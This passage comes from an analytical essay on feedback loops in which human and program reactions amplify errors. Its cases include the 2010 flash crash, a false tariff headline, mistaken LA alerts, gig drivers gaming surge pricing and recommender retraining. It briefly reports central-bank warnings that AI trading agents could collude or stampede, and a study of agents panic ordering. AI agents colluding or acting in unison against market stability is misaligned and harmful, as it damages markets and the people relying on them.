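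An AI agent can behave exactly as it did in testing and still amplify an error if the people and systems around it behave differently. Testers can miss this because they often look for changes in the agent's own behaviour under stress.

The explanation of the crash became more complicated in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with manipulation. He had used "spoofing", placing large orders he intended to cancel so that others would see heavy selling and react to it. The CFTC alleged that his orders on 6 May were worth at least $170 million and at times made up at least a fifth of all E-mini sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

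His plea doesn't settle what caused the crash. By the authorities' account, he stopped the program that placed these orders at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days when nothing collapsed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash. It may have weakened the market beforehand. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and later evidence hasn't overturned that. Spoofing works only because other traders react to what they see, so catching spoofers doesn't prevent an honest mistake from setting off the same reactions.

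### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin's essay *Endogenous Risk* (2003) describes the general idea behind these events. Endogenous risk is danger that people inside a system create or increase by reacting to it. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system, like a storm, which is equally likely whether or not anyone prepares for it.

Their best-known example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when crowds first walked across it in June 2000. Hundreds of people would almost certainly not fall into step by chance. But when the bridge moved a little, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and their adjustments pushed it further in the same direction. Testing the bridge with one walker at a time would not have revealed this problem. Engineers have since argued that walkers trying to stay upright can make a bridge sway even without falling into step.

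The same reasoning shows why records from calm periods are a poor guide. Suppose ten firms trade a share, and each is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others. All ten would be absent together only one time in ten billion. If they all leave whenever the same alarm goes off, that chance rises to the chance of the alarm. An analyst looking at ordinary days would mistake what is really one safeguard for ten independent ones.

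A crash can happen without bad news. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Huang and Wang in which firms limit how much they hold because being constantly available to trade is expensive. If enough people happen to sell at once, the firms reach their limits, and no one buys more until the price falls steeply. For an AI agent, the equivalent limit might be how many complaints a support team can handle in an hour.

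Danielsson and Shin's concept of endogenous risk is broader than second-order human responses because it also includes programs reacting to other programs. The flash crash involved both human and program reactions, and a threat model should separate them because they need different remedies. Changing a program's rule would slow the fund's selling but would not calm a frightened risk manager who suspects that the data are wrong.

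### A false headline about tariffs

On the morning of 7 April 2025, US share prices were falling sharply because of President Trump's new tariffs. When a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, about a possible 90-day pause in the tariffs, Hassett said the president would decide. Soon after 10 a.m., accounts on the social network X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and the news agency Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC.

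The S&P 500, which had been down by as much as 4.7%, jumped to a gain of 3.4%. Within about half an hour, the White House called the report fake news, and the index fell back. It ended the day 0.2% lower.

A person, not an AI agent, seems to have made the initial error. Programs that trade on headlines probably joined the rush to trade, but how much they contributed isn't public. An AI agent could still cause much the same thing by summarising an interview badly for a large audience. Traders saw the same mistake through several channels, and each repetition looked like confirmation.

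A trader who thought the headline had only an even chance of being true had a good reason to act on it, and a still better reason to act before everyone else. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, excluding China, and the index rose 9.5% in a day. Telling such traders to verify first is weak advice because the opportunity lasts seconds, too short for a check that takes minutes.

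The correction worked quickly because everyone knew who could settle the matter. On 6 May 2010, nobody could tell the whole market whether the prices were real, so each firm had to find out for itself. For an AI agent that publishes to many people, the threat model entry should name who can issue a correction that those people will believe, and how long it would take to reach them. Even a fast correction comes too late for some people, as it did for those who bought at the top and had already lost money by the time of the denial.

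### Evacuation alerts sent to all of Los Angeles County

Two days after wildfires broke out around Los Angeles in January 2025, county officials tried to warn people near a new one, the Kenneth fire, to prepare to leave. The warning went to phones across the entire county, which has nearly ten million residents. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but more mistaken alerts reached people that night and the next morning.

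Congressman Robert Garcia's office published the findings of its investigation in May 2025. Officials had marked the correct area on the map, but the boundary apparently failed to upload, probably because of a network problem, and the software didn't warn them that it was missing. The message mentioned only an evacuation warning "in your area", so a person 40 miles from the fire couldn't tell that it wasn't meant for them. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that drafts or sends warnings would depend on the same boundary data.

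The immediate danger was that people would leave unnecessarily and fill roads that others needed. Over time, false alerts could also cause alarm fatigue. Kevin McGowan, who ran the county's emergency management office, publicly pleaded with residents not to disable alerts on their phones. Missing a real alert can be far worse than receiving a false one. In western Altadena, where most of the Eaton fire's victims died, evacuation orders had come hours after that fire started.

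Some people complained and some reportedly said they would switch their alerts off, but there doesn't seem to be any published count of how many did. Such a count is hard to produce because the alerts are broadcast like radio and blocked by a setting on the phone, so the sender can't see who has blocked them. Experiments on false alarms make some loss of attention likely, but they don't show how many people switched their alerts off, so a threat model should label any number here as a guess. An organisation that sends alerts through its own app could compare how many people turn off notifications in the weeks before and after a false alert.

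A single event can therefore need two entries, one for the rush to leave and one for the loss of trust. The rush takes minutes, and a correction can limit it. But the correction is also another alert, so it could add to the loss of trust, which may last for months.

### The outages of November 2026

All the cases so far began with a mistake or a badly designed rule. People can also do harm by rushing to act on correct AI output.

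In October 2026, AI agents helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that governments and companies worked through the night on updates. The FBI advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to take their websites offline. Some services went down or ran with limits during this work.

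This case did not start with an error, since the flaws were real and some were more than ten years old. But it otherwise followed the familiar pattern. A great many organisations received the same warning on the same day, and they had less time to respond than careful testing of an update normally takes. Waiting was also risky, because attackers could read the warning.

A string of large outages followed between November 11 and 17. Failures hit Microsoft's email and office software, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the disruptions were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

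Officials have clearly linked only the NSA's outage to the October warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to come back up as expected after the PHP updates. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) repeats a newspaper's broader claim that attempts to fix AI-found flaws caused most of the failures. The organisations' own explanations don't support that. Microsoft said AI agents were not the cause and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, before the PHP warning. It hasn't said what the fix was for, so it could have been for another AI-found flaw. The aviation agency blamed work to replace a copper wire with fibre-optic cable.

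The public reacted to the cluster of outages as a whole. Ma (2026), in *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*, describes shoppers stocking up on emergency supplies at Costco and Walmart, and a FEMA official who withdrew extra cash. People had other reasons to be nervous, including a month of widespread cyberattacks and a steep fall in share prices, so nobody can say how much of the stockpiling the outages caused.

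I would treat this as a boundary case. The NSA's outage shows a harmful human response to correct AI output, but there is no evidence of a loop, because stocking up on food doesn't break computer networks. A loop could form if administrators who had suffered a bad update delayed the next one and left a real flaw open to attackers. A more accurate AI would not prevent any of this. The useful questions are how many organisations will receive a finding at once and how long they need to test a fix.

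### Trading agents that read the same news

Central banks now expect AI agents to create fast feedback loops of their own. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, considered what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that trading agents could also collude and could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, had said that agents reacting in unison might require new regulation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market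 meltdowns*.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also said that traders may come to rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, and that agents managing people's savings could move deposits faster than a bank can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

Speed alone can turn a false report into a cash shortage. In a hypothetical example, a bank can raise £50 million in cash an hour, and a false report makes customers want to withdraw £400 million. If they withdraw it over two days, the bank pays out about £8 million an hour and has time to disprove the report. If their AI agents move all the money within an hour, the bank is £350 million short.

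These warnings are forecasts, based so far more on reasoning and older crashes than on any observed failure of AI agents. Agents could also dampen a crash. In 2010, staff took about 15 minutes to check that their data were sound, whereas a capable agent might do that in seconds and start buying again. Whether this helps depends on how differently the agents judge the same situation, and the panic ordering by the AI agents in Joo and colleagues' study is discouraging.

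People who own agents like these may also hear of the reaction too late to stop it. A saver who would have waited a day before moving her money has let her agent decide when to move it. An analyst can therefore no longer assume that people will take time to react, and should ask what instructions they have given their agents in advance, as investors did in 2010 with their standing orders to sell.

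## Checking how workers adapt: algorithmic management

The feedback loop in a market crash can run in seconds. Other loops take weeks or months, which gives people time to correct them but makes the original error harder to recognise. By the time anyone checks, people may have adapted so well that the system looks correct in the records.

This is a particular risk in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, time and rate people's work. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) credits the term to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues.

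Suppose the clinic's agent allows ten minutes for follow-up visits that need fifteen. Doctors who don't want a full waiting room talk faster and write their notes in the evening, so the calendar shows visits that end after ten minutes. When the vendor retrains the agent on that calendar, the data support ten minutes, and perhaps nine. The way workers adapted to one target has become the data for setting the next. An analyst therefore needs a measurement of how long visits took before the clinic started using the agent.

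The best evidence comes from ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. Their software sets prices and offers jobs without a person approving each decision. This makes it similar to today's AI agents, though it handles a narrower range of tasks. Findings about workers' motives, such as needing the money and fearing the loss of an account, probably carry over well to AI agents, but the specific sums and timings probably don't.

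### Uber drivers who log off together

Uber raises fares in an area when passengers outnumber available drivers, a practice called surge pricing. The higher fare is supposed to attract drivers and discourage some passengers. But the software counts only drivers who are logged on, so a group of drivers can create an apparent shortage by logging off.

Möhlmann, Zalmanson and Henfridsson interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople. According to the University of Warwick in 2017, they found drivers organising mass "switch-offs". "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote. When another warned that Uber would notice, he replied that it already knew, because this happened every week. Other drivers avoided UberPOOL, where passengers share a car. One ignored UberPOOL requests for two or three days and then stopped receiving them, which was what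 he wanted, though he guessed that Uber meant it as a punishment.

Forum posts show that drivers discussed this tactic but not how often it worked. Drivers may boast about successes and keep quiet about losing an hour of fares. They may also keep effective methods private. A driver interviewed for *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* said he had to join private groups because people wouldn't explain their methods on open forums, which the companies were reading.

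Rosenblat and Stark's study found a different problem with surge pricing. Some drivers reported that many drivers would converge on a surge area at once, and the surge would vanish. "Don't chase the surge" became standard advice to newcomers. This resembles the over-correction in the beer game, because each driver responds to a shortage without counting the others already on their way. Passengers also gamed the prices by placing their pick-up pin outside the surge area and then phoning the driver with their real location. The study used about 1,350 items collected from five forums between December 2014 and September 2015, along with interviews with seven drivers. Rosenblat and Stark caution that these people may not represent drivers in general.

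The best quantitative evidence on log-offs comes from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said everyone there logged off five minutes before a plane landed and logged back on when the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

Weeks later, Schröder, Storch and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas (*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, 2020). At Reagan National Airport, the surge part of the fare jumped repeatedly during the evening, when roads were clear. The jumps didn't follow the passenger capacity of arriving planes, so ordinary demand doesn't seem to explain them. The drivers' account fits this only partly, because log-offs timed to landings should have produced some link between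 the jumps and arriving passenger capacity.

Schröder and colleagues found similar price patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They think drivers probably caused these too, but acknowledge that the data don't prove it, because they couldn't see how many drivers were logged on. Other causes are possible. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, cite research in which a pricing rule with only a high and a low price makes the supply of drivers fluctuate even when drivers aren't gaming the system.

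Zalmanson told Youn that only Uber could detect the practice with near certainty. Uber said the practice was not widespread. Drivers did log off together at one airport and probably at others, but nobody outside the company can say how often doing so raised fares.

### When logging off pays

Schröder and colleagues used a simple game to explain why drivers would coordinate. Two drivers wait for passengers and can log off briefly to raise the fare. Suppose the normal fare is $10, the surge adds at most $10, and an average of 1.5 passengers want a ride at any fare in that range.

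| Choice | Fare | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on | $10 | $7.50 each |
| One logs off | $13.33 | $13.33 for the driver who stays on, $6.67 for the other |
| Both log off, then return | $20 | $15 each |

A driver who logs off alone loses money, but two who trust each other to log off together can double their earnings, which is why a forum or a shared airport car park matters. If demand rises to 1.8 passengers, logging off pays whatever the other driver does. Logging off pays less often if higher fares drive passengers away.

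In a larger model, Yu and colleagues proved that mass log-offs can persist because no single driver gains by acting differently from the rest. But when there are enough drivers and passengers, these cycles reduce drivers' total earnings after waiting costs. Some drivers get the high fare, but many others get less than they would have at a steady price, and all of them wait longer. Passengers may pay less on average, though some can't get a car at any price while the drivers are offline.

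Yu and colleagues also showed that a suitable minimum fare prevents stable cycles, because drivers have less reason to log off. The Reagan drivers said they logged off because their pay no longer covered their expenses, so a higher minimum might address their complaint as well as the cycles. A cap on surge prices is less promising. Schröder and colleagues warn that it could even encourage artificial shortages where passengers are very sensitive to price.

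### Changing the rule instead of punishing the drivers

Uber redesigned part of its surge pricing. Under the old system, a surge multiplier of 1.6 added $3 to a $5 trip and $24 to a $40 trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) showed in *Driver Surge Pricing* that drivers could earn more by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside one, because a long trip might keep them busy when the next surge began.

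Uber's new system adds roughly the same dollar amount to every surge trip, with an adjustment for very long ones. Garg and Nazerzadeh used theory and trip data from another ride-hailing service, RideAustin, and found that this reduced the reward for refusing trips. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and their theory informed the system's design, so their evaluation is not independent. The change doesn't remove drivers' incentive to log off together, because a flat $10 bonus is still worth waiting for.

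Some redesigns end a tactic without fixing the problem that led to it. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* draws on 22 interviews with 18 American Uber drivers, as well as forum posts and app release notes. One driver became frustrated as fares fell. Other drivers taught him to wait where a surge was likely and log on only once it had started. He earned decent money until, by his account, Uber changed the system and the surge no longer appeared for him. He couldn't find another method, so he trained for a different job and stopped driving.

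A company that counted only surge manipulation would record a redesign that reduced it as a success, even if many workers left afterward. It should also count these departures, especially if the replacements make more mistakes.

### Shorter delivery times in China

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation into the food-delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me. A manager at a Meituan delivery station recalled that the maximum time for a three-kilometre order had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders lost money when they were late, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic. Their faster trips then became evidence that riders could meet a shorter limit.

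A small safety margin is enough to keep this loop going. Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes at a safe speed, and each month the platform sets the limit at the previous month's average. Riders aim to arrive 10% early in case a restaurant is slow. With a 40-minute limit, trips take 36 minutes, so the next limit is 36, followed by 32.4 and 29.2. Each rider was only trying to avoid a fine, and none wanted a 29-minute limit. The fall slows when riders can't go any faster. But if those who can't keep up leave, their slower trips drop out of the average.

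Delivery times can also fall for good reasons, such as better routes or more riders, so shorter times alone don't show a harmful loop. An analyst would need to compare them with road speeds, traffic violations and injuries.

The evidence on injuries is worrying but incomplete. *Renwu* cited Shanghai police figures showing that, on average, a delivery rider was injured or killed every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. The industry was growing quickly, so we can't tell from this figure how much was due to tighter limits and how much to more riders. Surveys of Chinese riders have linked time pressure to riskier riding, but they mostly rely on riders' own reports. Comparing accident rates before and after a change in the limit would be a stronger test.

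The platforms responded within days of the article. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. Many people objected that Ele.me's button made customers responsible for a limit that the company had set.

In July 2021 seven Chinese government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. In a campaign launched in November 2024, regulators warned against shortening delivery times in ways that increase lateness, traffic violations and accidents. Meituan then said it would phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025.

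Ending fines reduces the pressure to ride dangerously to meet a short time limit, but riders still have a reason to rush if being late brings worse ratings or fewer orders. If the platform adds a fixed eight minutes but keeps calculating the limit from hurried trips, those trips can still shorten it. A more reliable safeguard is a minimum time limit that the platform bases on test rides at legal speeds and doesn't update from riders' own times.

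### One cancelled job, three possible reasons

In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work. Riders lost access even when they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), because the system treated every absence as unreliability.

A declined or cancelled job is just as ambiguous, because the worker may be resisting a bad rule, exploiting a good one or coping with an error. The first example below comes from Yu and colleagues, the second comes from a forum post in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, and the third is invented.

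| Reason | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting a bad rule | DoorDash couriers decline a delivery until it pays at least $7 | Refusals fall when pay rises | Change the rule |
| Exploiting a good rule | A driver hides from a passenger for five minutes to collect the no-show fee | Fees are concentrated among a few drivers, in many places | Check that the driver really was at the pick-up point |
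| Coping with an error | A driver cancels because the map puts the passenger behind a locked gate | Many drivers cancel at the same place | Correct the map |

These reasons can overlap. The Reagan drivers were resisting low pay by exploiting a pricing rule that is useful when a shortage is real. Patterns in the data are only clues to workers' reasons, so the company should also ask workers why they acted as they did.

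Automatic punishment skips that step. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If a company trained fraud-detection software on all its past deactivations, the cleared workers would be included as examples of fraud, and the software would flag more people like them.

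### The drivers' case and the companies' reply

Workers argue that they adapt because they have no better way to defend themselves. The Uber drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study had about 15 seconds to accept a trip without seeing its destination or fare, and they risked losing their accounts if they cancelled unprofitable trips. Uber usually answered complaints with template emails. Drivers who can't see a rule, negotiate it or reach a manager can still change the information the software receives. Drive United, a drivers' group, told Youn that drivers were working within the companies' terms to cover their basic needs.

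Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* reports that Uber treats any attempt to game its system as fraud and said it had technical safeguards against the practice. Lyft warned that drivers could lose their accounts for manipulation. It also disputed the complaints about pay, saying that most of its drivers earned an average of $20 an hour. That figure doesn't settle the matter unless fuel and wear on the car have been subtracted.

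The companies' stronger argument is that gaming harms other people. Garg and Nazerzadeh point out that when some drivers refuse poor trips, others get more of them and passengers wait longer. The drivers have a convincing complaint about pay and hidden rules, but it is a weaker defence of mass log-offs, which may leave drivers as a group worse off. People will probably game the software if it gives them a reason to and they have no other remedy, which is the useful conclusion for a threat model.

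Explaining the rules to workers may not encourage more gaming. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each represented by an AI agent that tried to maximise the driver's income. The platform offered to pay idle drivers to move to other areas. The agents declined about 80% of these offers when they weren't told the rules and 25% when they were.

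Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% when the platform sent drivers to places where it had just lost passengers, but did not reduce it when the platform used a forecast of demand. This suggests that secrecy can itself cause resistance. But the agents had no memory and weren't set up to coordinate, so the simulation provides little evidence on whether disclosure would help drivers organise log-offs. It also tested AI agents seeking income, while human drivers may refuse a move because they are tired or want to go home.

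### What the EU Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives workers several ways to challenge a system without gaming it:

- Platforms must explain in plain language the main factors in their automated decisions, how much each one matters and how workers' behaviour affects the result.
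- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and request a review. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- The staff who oversee these systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish them for doing so.
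- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives.

These rules cover self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive's safety rules, which require platforms to assess accident risks and forbid systems that put undue pressure on workers, protect only people who legally count as employees. The directive presumes that workers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, but the platform can try to prove otherwise. A rider's employment status may therefore determine whether the platform has to check that its delivery times are safe.

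Human review will help less if reviewers approve nearly everything, as many did in the experiments on permission requests. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each fare or delivery time in advance. An evaluation every two years could miss a fast-growing problem. In the delivery example, the limit fell by more than a quarter in three monthly updates. A platform that retrains its software monthly should check for such changes every month.

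Most EU countries have not yet put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

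Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to present one. On deadline day the European Commission called on member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

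An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so many workers can't yet enforce these new rights against a platform. Older laws give them some protection. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to remove drivers.

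## Checking how audiences and creators adapt: recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each person sees, such as the videos in a feed or the products at the top of a search page. Ride-hailing drivers know that software manages them, and some deliberately change the information it receives. People scrolling through a feed mostly just want something to watch, but they still affect the system because it learns from what they click.

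That learning makes recommenders resemble today's AI agents more than the London dispatch software or the trading programs of 2010 did. But a recommender usually leaves the final choice to the user. An AI agent that picks and buys a product removes that choice, so errors that users now correct could last longer.

### How clicks and creators feed back

Imagine a recipe website whose recommender wrongly estimates that a visitor likes desserts. Her clicks can turn the error into evidence:

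1. The recommender puts a cake at the top of her page.
2. She clicks on it, partly because it is the first thing she sees.
3. The site records the click as a sign that she likes desserts.
4. After the next round of training, the recommender shows more desserts to her and to visitors with similar histories.

The people who write the recipes also react, usually more slowly:

1. Cooks notice that desserts get the most views.
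2. They publish more cakes and fewer soups.
3. Visitors who would rather have soup find few to choose from, and some click on cake.
4. The recommender trains on those clicks and promotes desserts further.

A visitor can weaken the error by scrolling down to a soup, but only while cooks are still writing soup recipes.

Most of the evidence covers only one or two steps of the feedback loop at a time, because researchers can rarely observe the whole loop. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues point out in *Human-AI coevolution* (2025) that the available data usually show what people chose, but not what the recommender offered them or how often the platform retrained it.

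Clicking the first item is one of the better-documented ways users respond to recommender systems. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of posts about academic papers on the social network Bluesky. Users were four times as likely to "like" a post that appeared first in their feed as one that never got higher than fifth. The feed put the newest posts first, so the difference didn't come from software ranking posts by how much users would enjoy them.

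### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested whether a single false vote could influence a crowd on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an extra up-vote or down-vote and left the rest alone. Randomizing separated the effect of the added vote from the effect of quality, since good comments attract votes anyway.

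The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also extra up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. The two reactions cancelled out in the final scores.

A false vote also led more people to vote. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team found little evidence that the false vote attracted a friendlier set of voters. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

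According to MIT News, false up-votes attracted more up-votes for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for comments on economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, a researcher who was not involved in the study, asked whether the site's users simply liked to vote things up. On a site where most people complain, false criticism might last longer than false praise.

An analyst shouldn't assume that users will correct an AI agent's mistakes equally in both directions. A restaurant owner has a strong reason to object to a rating that is too harsh but not to one that is too generous, so correcting a generous rating depends on disappointed customers taking the trouble to complain.

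### A music chart turned upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested a much larger deception in an online music market, where more than 12,000 participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. After real download counts had built up, the researchers reversed the chart for two groups of later visitors. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least, and so on. New downloads then added to these false counts.

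For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Weak songs gained downloads from their high positions and good songs lost downloads, though the very best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because many tried the weak songs at the top and didn't like them. An error can therefore leave people worse off even if the crowd eventually corrects it.

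van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and was more optimistic. He compared each promoted song with the one it had swapped places with, leaving out four pairs in which the swap had helped the better song. In all the others, the weaker song's lead shrank. The original number one, for example, had started at the bottom of a list long enough to need scrolling. Among the second half of visitors it got 75 downloads, against 74 for the song that had taken its place. In the other group it won by 99 to 58.

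These findings are compatible because a weak song at the top got more downloads than it would have earned on merit, but fewer than one would expect from its false count. Salganik and Watts ended the experiment while the better songs were still catching up, so nobody knows whether all of them would have succeeded.

### When a false lead lasts

Van de Rijt explains that a false lead can last only if the share of new people who choose the inferior option is at least as large as the share who chose it before.

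Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A if they decided alone, but a false count shows that 95% have chosen it. If people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of the next group choose A. If that group is as large as the one in the false count, A's overall share falls to 75%. In the group after that, 45% choose A, and its overall share keeps falling, so people can copy one another a great deal and still correct the error.

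Van de Rijt tried this with 5,068 people, who answered seven questions such as which of two pictures they preferred. On each question, between 31% and 41% of people who saw no counts chose the less popular option. He then showed others a false count that gave this option about 93% of the votes. The first hundred people chose it roughly half the time, later ones chose it less, and the false lead disappeared on all seven questions.

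In another version, people could choose only options that at least one of two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the experiment automatically recorded it as the new person's choice. The false lead now lasted in two of the seven cases.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be the inferior option's share so far, and c the chance that somebody who can see both options picks it. The chance that the next person ends up with it is:

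p² + 2p(1 − p)c

This is greater than p only when c is more than one half. At the start, with p at 93%, about 86% of people would see only the inferior option. If 55% of those who see both options pick the inferior one, its share of new choices is 93.7%, so its lead grows. If only 40% pick it, its share is 91.7%, so the error shrinks, but very slowly, even though most people who can compare the options reject the inferior one.

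This version is the better guide to an AI agent that buys things for people. If the agent orders the best-selling kettle without showing its owner any others, and counts the order as another sale, it acts much like the automatic choice in the experiment. The experiment used small samples and invented questions, so the mechanism is more likely to apply to such agents than the two-in-seven figure is.

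### Training on choices the recommender shaped

No system in the song or picture experiments retrained itself. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied retraining in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* by simulating communities of 100 users with several types of recommender. One type promoted popular items. Others used item features, the choices of a user's friends, or patterns in all users' past choices. For comparison, an ideal recommender had exact information on how much each user would enjoy each item.

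To measure how alike two users were, Chaney and colleagues divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and four are the same, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. Some similarity is good, since people with the same tastes should find the same films, so the researchers asked whether users became more alike than they would have with the ideal recommender.

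When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders were retrained after every round, users kept becoming more alike but were served no better. The users whose enjoyment fell furthest below the ideal tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to another user's. If a recommender's training data counts clicks on its own top suggestions as free choices, its estimates of a user's taste will gradually come to reflect its own influence.

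Several assumptions affect how far this result applies:

- **Tastes never change.** The users became more alike only in what they chose, so the simulation provides no evidence that recommenders alter what people like.
- **Users already know about 98% of what an item is worth to them.** This leaves a recommender little to teach them, so the simulation may understate its benefits.
- **Position has a strong effect.** A user picks the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to her more than six times as much. The results held with other versions of this rule.
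- **Everyone chooses exactly one new item in each round.** A bored user can't leave.
- **Creators don't react.** New items keep arriving whatever the recommender promotes.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. A new recommender that resembles the old one will look better than it is if a company tests it on choices that the old one shaped. Chaney and colleagues suggest recording what the system recommended along with what people did. In a preliminary trial, giving some choices more weight than others made users less alike and served them better. Ensign and colleagues' model of police patrols uses a similar correction, which gives less weight to evidence that the system helped to produce.

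The clinic could have the same problem. If its agent always offers Tuesday mornings first, many patients will accept, and retraining may teach the agent to treat this as a preference for Tuesday mornings. Randomizing the order of the offers for a few patients would show how much of the apparent preference comes from the order.

### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) come closest to observing the whole audience loop in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, which studies a short-video platform's week-long campaign to get people to go to bed. In the campaign's videos, celebrities told viewers to rest. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

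Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it had few clicks to learn from. The campaign produced the missing clicks, the recommender learned from them, and it went on promoting similar videos afterwards.

The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use. Why it lasted is less certain, because the platform didn't randomly switch the retraining on and off. Some viewers may have discovered a celebrity they liked. But the team found that recommendations changed after the campaign, and that the response varied with how much of this content people had seen before, which fits the retraining explanation.

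This case also shows that a loop can correct one error while making another worse. The recommender became better at predicting what people would watch at 3 a.m., the opposite of the campaign's aim. A threat model should therefore state which error it tracks. It should also treat any warning or correction an AI agent shows users as possible training data for that agent.

### Facebook rewards comments and gets arguments

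In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company's product teams had a new goal of helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family (Fortune, 2018).

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe how Facebook assigned points to interactions. A "like" was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. A holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a provocative article with 10 likes and 20 furious comments would score 610. The points measured how much people responded, so a post could score highly even if people weren't glad to have seen it.

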